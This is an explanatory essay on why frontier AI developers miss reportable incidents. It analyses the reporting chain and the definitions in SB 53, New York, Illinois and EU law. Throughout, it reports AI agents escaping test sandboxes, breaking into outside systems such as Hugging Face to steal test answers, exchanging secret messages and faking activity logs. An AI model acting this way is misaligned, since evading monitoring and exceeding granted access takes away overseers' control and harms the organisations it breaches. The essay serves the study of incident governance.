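# Why AI developers fail to self-report events they do not recognise as reportable, and how to design triggers that engineers notice

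## The steps between an event and a report

In the summer of 2026, AI developers discovered that their own models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The longest delay was about seven months, for a January break-in by one of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic already had the transcripts but did not find the break-in until it searched them in August. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed break-ins, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

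Lawmakers have begun to require AI developers to report certain dangerous events to a public authority. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") models, developers must report "critical safety incidents", a term New York has adopted with the same definition. The counterpart in the EU's AI Act is the "serious incident", defined in Article 3(49). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that the European definition rests mainly on harm that has already happened, while the Californian one also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

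These duties rely on the company that owes them to watch for the events that trigger them, judge whether those events count, and inform the regulator. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and dams. They distinguish two purposes, learning from failures and holding companies to account, and note that a single system seldom serves both, because people who expect a fine have a reason not to report.

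A reporting duty is a requirement, in law or in a company's own rules, to tell a named body about a defined kind of event. A reportable event is any event that meets the definition, whether or not anyone has noticed that it does, so a company can have many reportable events without having recorded any. The trigger is the fact or condition that, under the duty, obliges someone to report the event or pass it on. For example, *loss of control of a model that causes a death* describes a reportable event, while *an alert shows a model reaching a network outside its test environment* could serve as a trigger for the engineer on shift. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that drafters have to settle what counts as a reportable event before they can write a workable trigger. In the EU Act, the defined term is itself the trigger for notifying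 the authorities, but a company's internal rule can set a trigger with a lower threshold and plainer wording.

Such internal rules may appear in a frontier safety framework, a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples.

### Why the regulator depends on the developer

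The developer holds the logs. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an "inherent information deficit" between industry and government, and contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators can conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology. The deficit is worst for models used inside the company for tasks such as writing research code or generating training data. If a model runs only internally, there are no customers to complain about it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that policymakers can't see enough of this internal use to measure its risks, let alone govern them.

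Even the victims may not notice an intrusion. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two affected organisations the company had reached by then had detected the intrusion.

Developers also have much of the expertise needed to recognise reportable events. After its own agents broke into an outside platform in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that recognising such behaviour can require specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour). SB 53 reports go to a state emergency office, which is unlikely to employ specialists in all four.

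The dependence has exceptions. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, told OpenAI on 3 August that OpenAI's models had in some cases gone beyond the scope of a test begun on 25 July. A developer's own view is also incomplete. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes incidents in which the developer can observe the dangerous act, such as a model helping with a weapon, but cannot see the resulting harm because it happens outside the developer's systems.

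### The chain

Five things have to happen between a reportable event and a report, and different people are responsible for each.

The event must leave a trace that someone sees, such as a log entry, an alert, a transcript or an outage. The engineers who build and run the systems are closest to these traces, along with the evaluation staff who test models before release. Some of the people who could see them work outside the developer. In Anthropic's cases, a contractor, Irregular, had built the test environments, and neither company knew that the machines could reach the open internet. Software does much of the monitoring, but Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of production incidents.

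Someone must then notice that the trace is abnormal. This is often the job of on-call responders, who answer alerts at any hour and must separate false alarms from real faults. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are easy to dismiss because nothing has visibly gone wrong. Wei and Heim still count them as incidents. Mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

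The next step is recognition, which means seeing that an observed event may fall under a reporting duty. The engineer does not need to know the statute or be right about it, only to suspect that someone who knows it should look at the event. A responder can notice a fault without recognising that it may be reportable, and can diagnose it, repair it and close the ticket as ordinary technical work. Sociologists study a similar gap in research on legal consciousness, which is how ordinary people understand, use or overlook law in daily life. AI agents make recognition harder because their behaviour does not always fit the familiar categories of safety or security incident, as OpenAI acknowledged after the July intrusion.

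Escalation means passing an event from the person who noticed it to people with authority to judge it or act on it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out options for what evaluators at a developer should do with their findings. These range from no formal process, which spares the company extra procedure, to requiring evaluators to take their findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Evaluators could also escalate serious cases to government, which bypasses internal channels that have failed but increases the company's legal and reputational risk.

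It is often unclear from public documents who should receive a report. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the governance of a generic frontier developer from published frameworks and enacted laws. They could find no named person or body for four functions, including incident reporting. They acknowledge that companies may have assigned this responsibility without disclosing it.

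When a concern reaches the top of the company, it is still only a suspicion. Specialists must then determine whether the event meets the legal definition and, if it does, file a report. Lawyers interpret the definition, technical staff establish the facts, and executives are accountable for the result. In OpenAI's response to the July intrusion, outside counsel took part and the teams involved reported regularly to executives.

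If an event drops out at one step, no later step can recover it. Gomez and colleagues found much the same problem in reporting rules when they ran ten incidents through a set of escalation criteria. Triggers depend on definitions, and definitions are of little use without data that somebody holds. A trigger, however carefully drafted, will therefore miss events that fall into gaps in the definitions or the data.

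### Four reasons for silence

A regulator who receives no report cannot tell why. It may be that nobody saw the event, that people saw it but none of them recognised it as reportable, or that somebody recognised it and kept quiet. The law may also not have covered the event, in which case no report was due.

The break-ins that Anthropic found in old transcripts are close to a pure case of events that nobody noticed. By contrast, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that an internal team observed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know of the agents' message board or grasp what it meant. This does not settle whether those early signs met any legal definition of a reportable event.

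Failing to recognise a reportable event and choosing not to report it can look the same from outside. *Fix and forget or fix and report*, a qualitative study of incident reporting, quotes a nurse who described a colleague on a hectic shift picking up the wrong intravenous fluid, spotting the error and putting it back. The nurse had learned that this counts as a near miss and calls for a report, but thought that staff "would drown in paperwork" if they complied. Other nurses in the study ring a physician to correct an order in the wrong patient's chart and do not consider the error a near miss, because they had the chance to fix it. Neither episode produces a report. In *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, 1,551 of 2,200 operating-room nurses had seen a near miss within a year and only 478 of those had formally reported one, but these counts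 do not show whether the others failed to recognise the event as reportable or chose not to report it.

A company can handle an event correctly at every step and still file no report, because the law may not cover the event. Under the relevant clause of SB 53, theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company could detect a theft that caused neither within the hour, refer it immediately to its lawyers and correctly conclude that this clause requires no report. Many places have no reporting duty at all. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* contains 105 records on serious incident reporting, of which 27 are provisions that impose or recommend some form of reporting and 78 are confirmed absences of any such provision.

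Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Better logging helps with events that nobody sees, but not with a manager who withholds a report. Penalties and whistleblower protection may persuade the manager to report, but they don't help an engineer who doesn't know that the event matters. If the definition is too narrow, only the legislature or the regulator can widen it. Specialists who receive an event may also consider it in good faith and wrongly decide that it falls outside the definition, a failure that fits none of the four explanations neatly.

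### A worked example

The chain can be written as a product of conditional probabilities, where the upright bar means "given that":

P(report) = P(seen) × P(noticed | seen) × P(recognised | noticed) × P(escalated | recognised) × P(filed | escalated)

The formula applies only to reportable events, so it leaves out anything the law does not cover. Suppose a developer has 1,000 reportable events. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

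| Step | Invented probability | Events remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sees a trace | 0.8 | 800 |
| Someone notices that it is abnormal | 0.6 | 480 |
| Someone recognises it as possibly reportable | 0.4 | 192 |
| Someone escalates it | 0.8 | 154 |
| Specialists make the determination and file | 0.9 | 138 |

About 14% of events end in a report, even though three of the five steps succeed at least 80% of the time. Of the 862 unreported events, 608 go unreported because someone saw a trace and either took it for normal or did not connect it with a duty to report. The recognition gap is the share of observed reportable events that go unreported because nobody saw them as reportable. Here it is 608 out of 800, or 76%.

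Now suppose the company has money for one improvement. If it used a confidential channel and a promise of no retaliation to make people more willing to speak up, and this raised escalation from 0.8 to 0.95, the share of events reported would rise to about 16%. If it instead raised recognition from 0.4 to 0.8, the share would double, to about 28%.

Some of this contrast comes from the starting values. Doubling any factor doubles the result, but escalation, at 0.8, cannot double, and even perfect willingness to escalate would raise the total only to about 17%. It makes sense to target the weakest step, but we can't tell from invented numbers which step that is at a real AI company. A company's incident records omit events that nobody saw, so estimating the first factor requires searching old logs, and the search may still miss some events. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs,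 did not find the January break-in.

The steps may also not be independent. Multiplying the probabilities is still valid, because each one counts only the events that passed the step before. The comparison between remedies is less reliable, because it assumes that improving one step leaves the others unchanged. If a company doubles recognition by teaching staff to suspect borderline cases, staff may hesitate to bother a lawyer with them. If escalation fell from 0.8 to 0.6 as a result, about 21% of events would be reported instead of 28%. Later steps can also affect earlier ones. A nurse who dreads the paperwork has a reason to decide that a corrected error was never a near miss, and an engineer who expects trouble from a report has a similar reason to classify the event as a routine fault.

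## What AI reporting duties require someone to recognise

To recognise a reportable event, an engineer has to connect something on a screen with the wording of a statute or company policy. This would be easy under a rule that required a report whenever a model's weights left the company's network. But most current duties combine a fact the engineer can see with others that depend on events elsewhere or on a specialist's judgment.

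California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define in the same four parts. So far only California's law, SB 53, is in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

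The three laws cover "frontier models", meaning those whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. An engineer who sees an agent misbehave may not know whether its model exceeds that threshold. California and Illinois encourage reports about smaller models but do not require them.

### The American definition, piece by piece

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law in an archive of AI legislation, lists the four kinds of critical safety incident. The table separates what someone at work could observe from what else must be true before a report is due. The examples in the middle column do not come from the statute.

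| Kind of incident | What an engineer might see | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: someone gains unauthorised access to them, alters them or takes them | Odd access to weight files, a large transfer out of the network | Death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophe: a catastrophic risk materialises | A model giving weapons advice, an agent attacking another network | The harm comes from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
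| Loss of control of a model | An agent that keeps running after a stop command | It causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception: a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Falsified logs, a disabled monitor | No evaluation was designed to elicit the behaviour, and it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

A theft of model weights becomes reportable if it leads to an injury. Whoever took the weights would cause that injury later, and someone would have to trace it back to the theft.

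In the catastrophe category, the model must also have contributed in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Risks from information publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form do not count. People would notice a disaster on this scale without training, but it may take months to learn that a model contributed. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that a law confined to mass damage or loss of life gives governments little information they would not already have.

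SB 53 does not define "loss of control". An engineer might use the phrase for an agent that ignores a stop command, that finds a password nobody gave it, or that a customer has misconfigured. Under this category, the engineer's choice of label has no legal consequence until somebody is hurt.

Only the deception category requires no harm, so it is the only one whose facts could all lie inside the company. It also calls for the most judgment. An engineer can see a falsified log, but someone must then decide whether the model was deceiving the developer, whether this served to subvert controls or monitoring, whether a test was designed to produce the behaviour, and whether the episode demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The engineer could probably find out about the test by asking a colleague, but the team that writes the company's risk assessments would have to judge the risk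 of catastrophe.

All three laws require a report within 24 hours if an incident threatens to kill or seriously injure someone imminently, but only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. If thieves took a model's weights and seemed about to use them in an attack, the theft would not yet fall in the weights category because nobody had been hurt. The 24-hour duty would therefore not apply, although a sensible company would call the police anyway.

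Summaries of SB 53 disagree about whether property damage can make an incident reportable, largely because the act defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition that governs reporting, in the Business and Professions Code, limits the model-weights category to incidents that cause death or bodily injury. The definition in the Labor Code's whistleblower chapter, which helps determine which employees are protected, adds "damage to, or loss of, property". Gomez and colleagues quote the Labor Code wording when discussing reporting. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists loss of control resulting in "major property damage" as reportable, which matches neither definition. For reporting purposes, property damage counts only in the catastrophe category, which has a billion-dollar threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the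 Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also use the narrower wording.

A compliance officer who relied on the wrong summary would over-report, which does little damage. The confusion matters more because it reflects how people learn these duties. Few engineers will read the statute, and any training they get will come from a summary of it.

Filling in the reporting form also requires a legal conclusion. A report must give the date of the incident, a short description, whether it involved internal use of a model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. The public can use the same channel, a portal on the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Developers may amend a report once they know more, but a person who has seen something alarming and cannot explain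 which category it fits has no obvious way to complete the form.

### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

The break-in of July 2026 was a public test of the deception category. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI was internally testing the hacking ability of agents built from two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. Its researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to obtain the answers to the test. No one was physically injured and the financial harm was limited, so the three categories that depend on harm did not apply.

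Arnold and Llerena examine each element of the deception category. They think the agents may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since the agents bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its evaluation with stolen answers. On another reading, the agents simply used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

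They consider the evaluation element "arguably met". The agents were in an OpenAI evaluation, but it was designed to draw out hacking skill on a set task in a closed environment, not to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. SB 53's evaluation exception applies only to the deception category, and only to evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, omits both limits when it summarises the law as covering incidents "that happen outside of an evaluation". An engineer who relied on that summary would conclude that nothing in a test environment is reportable.

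They find materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. Greater autonomous hacking ability raises the potential consequences of what a model does, they write, but so do most capability improvements, and this breach was far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. They conclude that it is unclear whether the state laws cover the event.

The case for coverage is stronger than this suggests, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, and the breach involved both. The limited damage is weak evidence against coverage, since the deception category concerns risk and does not require harm. The statute does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. A company could use its own estimate from before the incident, the risk from its previous model,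 or the risk from models generally, and the breach might count as a material increase against one baseline but not another.

The evidence on deception has also strengthened since July. Mission Local describes a late-August report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations that OpenAI allowed to investigate, which found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs is much closer to deceiving the developer and subverting its monitoring than the conduct known in July.

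Before that report, at a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That description of the law is correct, but it does not identify which required element the hack lacked. Snow's view also does not bind a court, and the state's attorney general has opened an investigation of the hack.

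If the agency is right, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the event, so the lack of a report doesn't show whether its staff recognised it. Arnold and Llerena consider the question open. If they are right, a careful engineer could have understood everything that happened and still not known whether to call it a critical safety incident. Their main objection is that it often becomes clear whether an event involved deception or shows a higher risk only after an investigation, which the report is meant to start. They would require a report when information is unexpected, indicates advanced capability in a dangerous field, or exposes a failure of safety or security.

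Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said there that none of the frontier companies met SB 53's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because so few events are reportable, an absence of reports is hard to interpret.

Since the attack, OpenAI's leaders have called for SB 53 to be strengthened. They had opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. The governor's spokesperson says that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve, but the review built into the act covers only three definitions. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review does not cover "critical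 safety incident", so any recommendation to widen that definition will have to come from somewhere else.

### The European duties

The EU's AI Act requires two groups of providers to report "serious incidents". Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, must report them to national authorities. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, including the frontier developers, must report relevant information about them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

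Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU definition is easier to meet than the Californian one for property damage, because serious harm to property counts without a billion-dollar threshold. But its fundamental-rights provision is harder for an engineer to apply. Gomez and colleagues point out that before this provision can work as a trigger, somebody has to list the relevant obligations, decide what would infringe each of them, and translate the results into signs that appear in a developer's data. An engineer might see that a hiring tool ranks women lower than men with similar records,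 but a court would have to decide whether this infringes EU equality law.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, to postpone them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It had published draft guidance on Article 73 for consultation in September 2025. The duty in Article 55 does not depend on this timetable and has applied since August 2025.

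The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out more detailed reporting duties for general-purpose models. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show how they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so. Signatories have two days to send a first report after becoming aware that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

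The five-day category is much closer to what an engineer sees. It expressly includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, including by the model itself, and does not require a death. An engineer who finds an agent inside another company's servers has seen nearly all of the relevant facts, although someone must still judge whether the breach is serious. Under this wording, the Hugging Face breach looks far more reportable in the EU than in California. It is less clear how far the European duty covers a company's internal tests, since Article 55 concerns models on the EU market and one of the two models in the breach was unreleased.

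### Ten incidents on paper

For their stress test, Gomez and colleagues built a procedure of eight criteria and applied it to each of the ten incidents. At each point, they asked what evidence would have been available and whether it would have led to escalation. They then varied the facts to see when the answer changed.

An assessor using the procedure first checks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is in scope. The assessor immediately escalates three kinds of event, whether or not anyone has been harmed: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the removal of model weights, and a developer's loss of control. For other incidents, the assessor checks whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, then rates the kind and severity of the harm. The remaining criteria cover spread across borders, irreversible harm across borders, and near misses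 that reveal a weakness in other systems.

The procedure classified five of the ten incidents as "escalate", meaning they need international coordination. These included a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and the mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the image generator of xAI's Grok. It classified two as "alert", including a database left exposed by Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. It discarded the other three. One of these was a school shooting. OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with the attacker beforehand, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The procedure discards this case because the AI could have helped detect the danger but did not cause it. A developer's failure to escalate a warning is therefore not an incident under these criteria.

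From the exercise and a reading of the EU Act and SB 53, Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that lead to under-detection.

The most familiar mistake is to require a report only after harm is confirmed, when the danger is visible earlier. By contrast, the World Health Organization's regulations require countries to notify it of even a single case of smallpox.

Reviewers who judge incidents one at a time can also miss how serious an episode is. At the peak of one episode, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A single image might rate two or three on a five-point severity scale, while the whole episode rated four or five.

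The paper also identifies thresholds that nobody can test in practice, such as the fundamental-rights provision. SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars are precise, but they leave out moderate harm, such as a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. EU rules for banks and other financial firms fall between the two, with thresholds such as an outage of more than 24 hours or one that affects over 10% of users, both of which an engineer could read off a dashboard.

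The last pattern is harm that does not occur as a distinct event. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. These conversations happen all the time, so no alert marks the start of an incident and no particular engineer is on shift when it happens. One proposal is to watch for abnormal changes in the rate or severity of such harm, but developers would first have to agree on what to count.

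The stress test is stronger evidence of how definitions fail than of how often they fail. The authors chose the ten incidents and designed the procedure, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge the incidents differently. They also applied their own criteria, so the results do not show which incidents SB 53 or the EU Act would have covered. Their severity ratings are hard to reconcile with the results. Escalation on severity requires a rating of four, and neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached four in any single category of harm, yet both escalated once the authors assessed them in aggregate. The four patterns are better supported than the tally, because a reader can check most of them against the statutes.

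### Triggers in company frameworks

A company can write its own reporting triggers in plainer language than legislation, but the best-known triggers in frontier safety frameworks are for deciding when a model has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards, rather than when to report an event.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" capability levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For example, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for weapons-related knowledge and for automating AI research, and it committed the company to notify the US government when a model needed more than the basic level of protection. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework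 sets "critical capability levels" and uses test results to warn when a model is getting close to one. If a model reaches one of these levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to inform the appropriate authorities.

Evaluation teams apply these thresholds to a model, usually before release and over days or weeks. A responder whose alert shows an agent on an outside network would not learn what to do next from any of the three sets of thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but not to describe what an engineer would see when one occurs.

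In California, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, depended on a few words in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI was treating the model as its first to reach High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework called for safeguards at this level against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards, which would breach the framework and therefore SB 53.

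OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it did not believe this model had that autonomy. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous, but said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report published with the model and was confident that it was complying with the law. Its critics answered that the text was clear and that the company should have amended it before the release.

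The two sides largely agreed about the facts but disagreed about whether one condition in a document depended on another. OpenAI had written the document itself, and both sides had time to study it. An engineer in the middle of an outage has much less time and often has only part of the text.

### When the clock starts, and whose knowledge counts

Reporting deadlines run from the moment when the company knows something. The laws differ on what it has to know.

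| Duty | What starts the clock | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Discovering" the critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Determining that one has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becoming aware of the serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure |
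| EU Code of Practice | The developer becoming aware of its model's involvement | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it (codified section, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack), but does not define "discovering". On a narrow reading, a company discovers a critical safety incident only when someone there realises that it is one. On a broad reading, it does so as soon as someone there learns of the event, even if they take it for something else. If an engineer fixes a reportable event as a routine fault, the 15 days do not begin on the narrow reading, and the company can remain unaware indefinitely without missing a deadline.

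Illinois closes most of this gap. The reporting period there starts when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. If the facts would have persuaded a reasonable person, the period starts even if nobody at the company forms that belief, so a developer can miss the deadline because its staff failed to see what the facts meant.

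New York's legislature arrived at a similar rule in stages. The governor's December 2025 signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), described a deadline of 72 hours after a company determined that an incident had occurred, so a company could have postponed the deadline by postponing its determination. The amended law keeps this starting point and adds the Illinois one, joined by "or". It does not specify which applies when they differ, but the addition would achieve little unless the deadline ran from whichever came first. The sponsor's announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, supports this reading, since it describes a duty to report whenever a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred.

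These differences can shift the deadline by weeks. Suppose an engineer sees a reportable event on 1 June, mentions it to a manager on 11 June, and the company's lawyers determine on 21 June that it qualifies. In California, the report is due on 6 July under the narrow reading of "discovering" and on 16 June under the broad one. In Illinois, it could be due on 4 June, a week before the manager hears of it, if the engineer had sufficient facts and the engineer's knowledge counts as the company's.

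None of the three reporting clauses settles that last point. They refer to what the "frontier developer" discovers or learns, and the developer is normally a company. California's Civil Code generally treats a principal and an agent as each having notice of what the other knows and ought, with ordinary care, to pass on. Applied to SB 53, this rule might make an engineer's knowledge the company's, but that would depend on whether the engineer ought to have passed on something that nobody had explained was important. Under American medical device rules, by contrast, a manufacturer generally counts as aware of a reportable event when any of its employees becomes aware of it.

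SB 53 defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and requires developers to notify these employees of their rights and responsibilities under the whistleblower provisions. The reporting clause does not use the term, and an on-call engineer who keeps servers running may not be a covered employee. SB 53 does not require developers to train covered employees or on-call engineers to recognise a critical safety incident.

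Under Article 73, the provider's 15-day reporting period can also start when a deployer, such as a hospital that uses the system, becomes aware of a serious incident. Deployers must inform the provider immediately when they identify one. If a hospital is slow to do so, then on a literal reading some of the 15 days would pass before the provider hears about the incident.

A company can also hold the facts without any one person knowing them. It would be strange to say that Anthropic had discovered the January break-in, or learned the facts, when nobody had read the transcripts. The question is harder when several employees each know some of the facts, as at OpenAI before the July intrusion. Together, these facts might support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, even though each employee sees only an oddity in their own system. Neither the New York nor the Illinois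 reporting clause specifies whether a company has "learned" facts that its employees hold separately. New York's new AI office could answer this question by regulation before the first deadlines start to run in January.

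## How ordinary people miss the legal side of events

For more than forty years, sociologists have studied how people connect what happens to them with the law, mostly by looking at people who could have made a legal claim but did not. People often miss the legal side of an event even when their own income, home or health is at stake.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path from an experience to a dispute into three changes in how a person sees the experience: naming, blaming and claiming.

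Naming means realising that an experience has harmed you. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a basis for compensation, only when they began to see their condition as a problem.

Blaming turns the harm into a grievance. The person must hold someone else at fault, feel wronged, and believe that something could be done, as when a worker holds the asbestos manufacturer responsible. Claiming means taking the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asking for a remedy. If the other side refuses, or delays in a way that looks like refusal, the claim becomes a dispute.

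Many harmful experiences never become legal disputes. Some people living downwind of a nuclear test site may have cancer without knowing it. People who blame themselves for an experience are less likely to see it as harmful, or to complain if they do. Others complain to friends but never to the person they hold responsible. Felstiner and colleagues wrote that most experiences that never become disputes drop out early, and suspected that naming, or recognising that an experience was harmful, matters more than any later decision. They were proposing a framework, though, and relied on other people's research for the first claim.

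Naming is hard to measure because a researcher who asks shipyard workers about their symptoms may cause them to notice that they are ill. Felstiner and colleagues suggested using evidence that does not depend on what people have noticed. A researcher could read house buyers' loan contracts to find the unfair ones, or compare the number of people who know they have cancer with the number expected from their exposure to radiation. An AI company faces the same difficulty in counting the reportable events its engineers have missed, so it has to search old logs.

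Popular reforms such as waiving court fees and providing legal services mainly help people who already have a dispute, so Felstiner and colleagues feared that these reforms would do little for people who had never seen their experience as an injury. A confidential channel for raising concerns likewise does little for people who don't realise they have a concern to raise.

Sometimes an example is enough to change how people see an experience. A woman in Chicago described on television how she had won damages from the police after being strip-searched during a routine traffic stop, and hundreds of women called the station with similar stories. They already knew what had happened to them, but the programme showed them someone treating the same experience as a legal wrong.

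Later researchers have questioned whether the three changes form a neat sequence. Pleasence, Balmer and Reimers (2011), in *What Really Drives Advice Seeking Behaviour?*, warn against assuming that blame is a first step towards legal action, because a person can hold someone responsible in a causal, a moral or a legal sense. They cite data from a British royal commission on personal injury, which asked people whether somebody else had caused their injury and, separately, whether anyone might have been held responsible for it. People who thought somebody else had caused their injury, but that no one could be held responsible, made legal claims at the same rate as people who answered no to both questions. Claims were much more common among people who thought someone could be held responsible.

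This distinction matters for engineers, whose reviews after an incident usually look for the cause and may never touch on legal responsibility.

Other people also influence whether someone notices the legal side of an event. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that use or cite the framework, identifies the surrounding institutions and the people someone talks to about a problem as particularly important. For an on-call engineer, those people are mostly other engineers. If they treat an odd event as harmless, the on-call engineer will probably do the same.

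### Law as something remote

Research on legal consciousness offers one reason why people overlook the law in ordinary events. *What makes a legal problem?* (Balmer, Denvir and colleagues, 2026) summarises three attitudes to the law that the sociologists Patricia Ewick and Susan Silbey described in 1998. People who stand "before the law" revere it as too grand for everyday problems. People who are "with the law" treat it as a game between two sides, to play when the likely gain makes it worthwhile. People who are "against the law" see it as powerful but arbitrary, and look for ways around it.

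An engineer could hold any of these attitudes. One who reveres the law might never connect it with a failed test on an ordinary workday. One who sees the law as a game might leave it to the company's lawyers. One who distrusts the law might describe an event in a ticket so blandly that no lawyer would ask about it. Only the first engineer has failed to recognise the event, and explaining the law better would not change the third engineer's behaviour.

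### What people call their problems
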